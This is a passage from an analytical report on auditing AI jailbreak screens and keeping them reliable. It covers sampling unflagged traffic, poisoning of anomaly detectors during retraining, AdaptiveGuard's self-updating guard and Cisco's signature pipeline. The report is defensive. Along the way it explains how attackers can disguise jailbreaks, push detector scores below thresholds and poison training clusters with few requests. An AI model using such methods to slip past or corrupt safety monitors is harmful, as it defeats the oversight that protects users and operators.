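Separating API refusals from the model's own is useful, but it gives more information about successes than about failures. In a strict serial cascade, a block from outside the model means that the screen flagged the request and the second layer confirmed it. A harmful answer could mean either that the screen missed the request or that the screen flagged it and the second layer wrongly cleared it. The model's own refusals also hide the screen's mistakes, because the test records a success when the model declines a request, even if the screen would have let a harmful reply through.

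According to the leaderboard, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks that got Gemini 3.1 Pro to help with cyberattacks, even though Google has put probes into live versions of Gemini. A probe may have missed these attacks, a later stage may have cleared them, or FAR.AI may have sent traffic that no probe covered, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

Timm and colleagues credit the strength of Fable 5 and Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible given the two companies' histories, but the test did not remove any layer to see what changed. FAR.AI gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts of successful attacks. A company that still had its logs could use the transcripts to look up each request and check whether its screen had raised an alarm.

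## Auditing unflagged traffic and learning from it

FAR.AI's transcripts cover only the attacks it tried. To find out how many others got through, a company has to examine requests that raised no alarm. If the company also trains its detectors on that traffic, any attacks hidden in it become examples of normal behaviour.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator selects unflagged requests, giving each the same chance of being chosen, and has a person or a stronger detector judge each one selected. The share of attacks in the sample is then an estimate of their share in all unflagged traffic. This directly tests the assumption that unflagged requests are benign, which counting alarms cannot do.

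Attacks are rare, so a random sample of unflagged requests can easily miss them. In the million-request example, 90 attacks pass among about 950,000 unflagged requests once attackers have adapted to the screen, compared with 5 before they adapted. If a share *p* of unflagged requests are attacks, a random sample of *n* requests contains no attacks with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares the two cases.

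| Requests in the sample | Chance of no attack if 5 passed | Chance of no attack if 90 passed | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 91% | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 95% | 39% | 167 hours |
| 32,000 | 84% | 5% | 533 hours |

Finding no attacks in a sample of 10,000 requests is weak evidence that the screen works, because that result is only about two and a half times as likely when the screen works as when it has failed. By the usual 95% limit, a clean sample of that size is compatible with up to about 285 attacks among the 950,000 unflagged requests. The example has only 100 attacks in total, so the operator could not rule out that the screen had missed all of them. The sample would need about 32,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack.

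Measuring recall takes more data than detecting a failure. A sample of 32,000 requests would contain about three attacks on average. If it contained exactly three, the 95% range for attacks missed per million requests would run from about 18 to 260. With about ten confirmed attacks among the flagged requests, recall could be anywhere from 4% to 35%. This estimate is very rough, but it shows that the screen no longer catches 95% of attacks.

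The required sample size depends on how rare attacks are and hardly at all on the volume of traffic. A service with a billion requests a month needs the same sample of 32,000 as one with a million, if attacks make up the same share of traffic. Large developers can therefore audit more easily than small ones.

### Recognising an attack in the sample

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack. If they recognise only half, the operator must audit about 63,000 requests for the same 95% chance of finding one. If they recognise none, every audit will find no attacks, however many the screen misses. This is a danger because the attacks that get through are the ones that look most normal, at least to the screen.

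A human reviewer may catch a disguised attack that the screen misses, because the screen may measure only a few statistics or activations, while a person can take several minutes to read both the request and the reply. But the reply may also be disguised, and a reviewer with no training in chemistry may not see why an ordinary-looking answer matters. An operator can estimate how often reviewers miss attacks by secretly mixing attacks from red-teamers into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers report. The estimate is probably optimistic if real attackers use disguises that the red-teamers have not thought of.

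Reviewers also mistake harmless requests for attacks. If they do this with one harmless request in a thousand, a sample of 32,000 produces about 32 false reports and three real ones, so someone has to check each report again. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe a platform that the networking company Cisco uses to protect AI applications. They warn that labels for harmless data must be extremely accurate, because the labels become unworkable if their error rate exceeds the detector's target false-positive rate.

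In a cascade, the second layer can review unflagged requests more cheaply than people can. Sending it a random 1% of them would add about 9,500 checks per million requests to the 50,000 it already makes, or 19% more work. The sample would reach 32,000 after about 3.4 million requests, and people would need to read only what the second layer marked. This would reveal attacks that get past the screen but not the second layer. Attacks that get past both would stay hidden, so people should still read a small random part of the sample.

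Privacy problems are harder to solve with more computing. Almost all of the 32,000 requests come from people who have done nothing wrong, and some contain medical questions or company secrets. Cisco's platform stores customers' prompts only with their permission and, where applicable, removes or reduces personal information. Such limits are reasonable, but they make the audit sample less random. An attacker can choose a service or setting that keeps prompts out of the sample, and the audit then measures the screen's performance only on customers who agreed to share their data.

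### Choosing what to review

Nearly all randomly sampled requests are harmless, so operators have good reason to look first where attacks seem more likely, such as just below the threshold. Suppose an operator samples 10,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. The sample will contain about nine attacks if half of the 90 missed attacks are among those 50,000, but none if the attackers have pushed their scores well below the threshold, as Wagner and Soto did against pH. Swanda and colleagues sample both detections and near-misses for human review, in proportion to their risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. This is an efficient way to find mistakes near the threshold, but finding no attacks there provides no evidence about the rest of the traffic.

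Reviewing traffic by account works well if the same people attack repeatedly. Suppose three accounts send all 100 attacks in the example, about 33 each, and the screen has an independent 10% chance of flagging each attack. Each account then has about a 3% chance of never being flagged. If each account also sends 100 harmless requests, the operator can find nearly all of the missed attacks by reading the histories of the accounts with a confirmed attack, about 400 requests in total. If 100 different accounts send one attack each, the ten flagged accounts have no other attacks in their histories, so this method finds none of the 90 missed attacks. It also fails if an attacker has a disguise that the screen never flags.

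Some attacks become visible only over a whole conversation. Gradual attacks are one example, and Google's probe missed about a quarter of them. An operator could sample conversations instead of single messages, but would then be more likely to miss rare attacks altogether. Suppose the 950,000 unflagged messages form 95,000 conversations of ten messages each, and the 90 hostile messages make up nine of those conversations. Reading 3,200 random conversations takes as much work as reading 32,000 messages, but the chance of including a hostile conversation is only about 27%. Sampling single messages and opening the surrounding conversation only when a message seems odd keeps the higher chance of finding an attack, as long as the hostile message seems odd enough on its own to make the operator open the conversation.

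Once an attack is known, the operator can search old traffic for earlier uses of it. Cisco's platform scans all stored prompts with its signatures to find problems and gaps. Before releasing updated signatures, the company runs them over the stored prompts and inspects what has changed. Swanda and colleagues present this step mainly as protection against unexpected results, but an old prompt that matches a new attack signature may also be an attack that the earlier version let through. Such a search needs little human reading and can show when an attack first appeared and which accounts used it. The number of real matches gives only a lower limit on how many attacks the old system missed, because the search finds only attacks that resemble the known one.

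Retrospective searches also require operators to keep old prompts. An operator who deletes conversations after a week cannot discover an attack that stopped a month ago. Keeping conversations for years, however, means that a breach could expose far more private material.

### Attacks in the training data

Many operators retrain their detectors on recent traffic. The easiest source of examples to label harmless is the traffic the current screen did not flag, which includes any attacks it missed.

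Even a tiny share of wrong labels can matter when training a classifier if the errors all concern the same kind of attack. Suppose the 100 attacks in the example share a disguise that no harmless user writes. At 10% recall, ten of them enter the new training set labelled harmful and 90 labelled harmless. A classifier that learns these proportions will give the next such attack about a 10% chance of being harmful and will probably let it through. More than 99.99% of the examples labelled harmless are still correct, so overall label quality would look excellent. At 95% recall, the same procedure would have labelled 95 of the attacks correctly and 5 wrongly, and retraining would have helped.

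Anomaly screens learn without examples labelled harmful, so nothing offsets attack traffic that is mistaken for normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how such contamination affects a detector that uses principal component analysis to monitor large networks. This method finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across a network's links, such as the daily rise and fall, and treats whatever they leave unexplained as suspicious. An attacker who plans to flood a target can send extra traffic along the same route while the detector is learning. The detector then learns to treat variation on that route as normal, so less of the later flood is left unexplained.

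A moderate amount of extra traffic brought the detector close to random performance. The detector is also vulnerable to the slow approach that the NIST guide warns of, in which the attacker adds a little more extra traffic before each retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues tested a defence that replaces the ordinary calculation with one from robust statistics that gives extreme values less influence. It withstood the poisoning far better than the original. This kind of defence is useful because the operator does not first have to find the contaminated examples, which the screen has already failed to flag.

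### How far a limited attacker can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how much contamination an attacker needs to defeat one simple detector. The detector represents each request as a point, calculates the average of its training points, and flags any new request more than a distance *r* from that average. It adds each accepted request to its training data. An attacker who knows the detector and its data can send requests at the edge of the accepted region nearest the planned attack. Each request moves the average slightly towards the attack, until the detector accepts the attack itself.

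When an attacker can send unlimited traffic, it matters a lot whether the detector discards old training points. If it starts with *n* points and keeps them all, *i* attack points can move the average by at most *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*). Moving it by *r* takes about 1.7*n* points, and moving it by 3*r* takes about 19*n*, because each new point counts for less than the one before. But such a detector adapts to real changes in traffic just as slowly. If the detector instead keeps only a fixed number *n* of points, the average can move by *r* × *i*/*n*, so moving it by 3*r* takes only 3*n* points. In tests with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original training points.

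If harmless traffic keeps arriving, it limits how far an attacker can move the average. Suppose a share *ν* of the training data comes from the attacker. Each attack point pulls the average outwards in proportion to *r*, and each harmless point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The two balance when the average has moved by *r* × *ν*/(1 − *ν*). An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move it by about 5% of *r* on average, and one with 20% can move it by 25% of *r*, however long the attack continues.

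The attacks that Kloft and Laskov examined lay 6% to 18% of *r* outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to send 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an attack calculated to need 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Sending that much traffic to a busy website would be expensive and conspicuous.

This calculation assumes that the detector always accepts harmless requests. In fact, as the average moves, some harmless requests end up outside the accepted region, raise false alarms and stop pulling the average back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a longer report by Kloft and Laskov, turns these false alarms into a defence. If the false-positive rate exceeds a limit *α*, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and stops learning for a while. The average movement then stays below

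*r* × [*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)]

An attacker who controls 5% of traffic can move the average by at most about 5.8% of *r* when the false-positive rate is limited to 0.5%, compared with 5.3% if the detector accepted all harmless requests. In their simulations, Kloft and Laskov measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless requests held out from training, and judged 0.5% a reasonable limit. They suggest storing new traffic for a period such as 24 hours so that the operator can estimate this rate before the detector learns from any of it.

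The defence needs a supply of requests that the operator knows to be harmless, because otherwise the operator cannot tell which alarms are false. It may also stop the detector from adapting when it most needs to, because a popular new product could change what customers ask and raise as many false alarms as an attack. The simulations drew all their harmless requests from one fixed collection, so they did not test this possibility.

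It is uncertain how far the results extend to more complex detectors. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders for industrial control systems. These neural networks learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, and they flag whatever they reconstruct badly. The study suggests that such detectors may resist gradual poisoning better than simpler ones, even when they keep learning during use. This finding may not carry over to chatbots, because users can type almost anything, whereas physical laws constrain how an industrial plant behaves.

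### Contamination in screens for language models

An attacker's share of traffic would be tiny in most chatbots. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then by the formula for the simple detector, the attacker can move its average by only 0.01% of *r*. This limit gives less protection to a screen with many separate models of normal traffic, such as the one with up to 200 clusters that Chen and colleagues tested. With a million training examples spread evenly over 200 clusters, an attacker would need about 176,000 requests to supply 15% of all the data, but only about 880 to supply 15% of one cluster. On a large service, 880 extra requests would probably go unnoticed. The 15% figure is only a guide, because the formula describes a different detector. Even so, an operator who retrains such a screen on live traffic should limit each account's share of every cluster as well as of the total.

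Some recent screens learn from a small fixed set of examples instead of updating continuously. This prevents slow poisoning, but a single bad example can do more damage. For example, a screen might measure an activation's distance from normal in standard deviations. If the activation has a standard deviation of 1 over 200 harmless examples, an attack that differs from the average by 20 scores 20. If one of the 200 examples is instead such an attack, the average hardly moves, but the standard deviation rises to about 1.7, and the next such attack scores about 11.5. With ten attacks among the 200, it scores about 4.

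The examples have to match the work the screen will monitor, as they did for LCF, so an operator may be tempted to take them from live traffic. Having people check 200 prompts takes very little effort compared with an audit and seems well worth doing.

### Updating after an alarm

An operator can also learn from inputs that do set off an alarm. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for chatbots that updates itself when it detects a new kind of jailbreak. In the paper's preliminary test, an existing guard model, LlamaGuard-8B, blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but only 12% to 50% of them when disguised, depending on which of three known disguises the researchers used.

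AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2 to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe, and blocks the unsafe ones. It also uses GPT-2 to measure the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from ordinary safe prompts and from ordinary unsafe ones. If the smaller of the two distances is unusually large, the prompt counts as out of distribution, and the guard retrains a small part of itself on it. An ordinary harmful request is close to other unsafe prompts, so it doesn't count as an anomaly, and the system relies on the classifier to catch it.

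In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the anomaly detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. This implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At those rates, if one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, only about one flagged prompt in 365 would be one. The system would then need another way to select which flagged prompts to learn from, since a guard that treated them all as attacks would learn to block unusual but harmless questions. In the learning experiment, every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak.

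The guard learned quickly from those prompts. For each kind of jailbreak, Yang and colleagues trained it on one example at a time and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best block rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard trained the same way, although some kinds took up to 38. When they trained a single copy on all ten kinds in turn, it blocked every test example of each kind right after the updates for that kind. The researchers conclude that it also retained what it had learned about earlier kinds, but they did not retest those kinds after later updates, so the scores do not show this.

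The updates did little harm to performance on ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on these prompts, which combines recall with the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, stayed at about 85%, while LlamaGuard-8B's ended at about 80%. The comparison is not quite even, because AdaptiveGuard's developers had trained its anomaly detector on about 17,000 jailbreak prompts from another collection, and some may have resembled those in the test.

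The learning experiment took all its prompts from the 992 jailbreaks that the anomaly detector had already flagged. The other 58 were not used for training or testing, so the perfect block rates do not include them. An updated classifier might have caught some of them, since they used the same ten disguises. The experiment also did not test jailbreaks designed to evade the anomaly detector. A jailbreak that the detector does not flag triggers no update, and if the classifier also rates it safe, AdaptiveGuard treats it as benign.

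This kind of learning limits how long a disguise works. Suppose the anomaly detector flags each use of a new disguise with independent probability *q*, and the guard can learn the disguise from two flagged examples. On average, the detector misses 2(1 − *q*)/*q* uses before it flags the second example. That is about 0.1 uses at 95.5% recall, 18 at 10%, and 198 at 1%. Even a detector with low recall can therefore be useful if the guard learns from what it catches and attackers keep using the same disguise, but the guard can't learn a disguise that the detector never flags.

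### Learning from attacks elsewhere

Cisco's platform can respond to an attack that none of its detectors has flagged, if someone has noticed it. Every night the platform collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. Analysts can add other sources, including the company's own research. A program scores each item from 0 to 5, and analysts review those above a threshold.

The analysts then write signatures for attacks with recognisable wording. Signatures are quick to release and have predictable effects, so they provide protection while the company generates training examples and retrains its machine-learning detectors. A new detector first runs in shadow mode beside the old one. The whole process takes several days to weeks. The company keeps the old version available in case the new one starts blocking harmless requests.

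The scoring formula gives full weight to an attack technique's priority and the credibility of its source. It gives half weight to the importance of the affected models and to ease of implementation, which includes whether a signature could detect the attack. An attack written in ordinary prose has no fixed wording to match, so it would presumably score lower on ease. The effect is limited because ease can change the final score by less than one point out of five, but it would lower the scores of the attacks that an anomaly screen is also most likely to miss.

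The platform examines some unflagged traffic by running stored prompts through current and forthcoming versions of the guard, detectors from other companies and its own signatures. If one of these flags a prompt that the guard originally passed, an analyst can investigate. This covers far more of the prompts customers let Cisco keep than a random sample could, but it would still miss an attack that no detector flags.

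Swanda and colleagues write that business customers' use of the platform has validated its effectiveness, but they report no measured gain. They do not give the number of attacks that a new signature stopped, the time from first report to protection, or recall before and after an update. The design is plausible, since a published jailbreak can spread to many users within days and a signature released quickly could stop most of the copies. The design offers much less protection against an attacker who finds a disguise, tells nobody and uses it sparingly, because there is no report to collect and perhaps no alarm to investigate.
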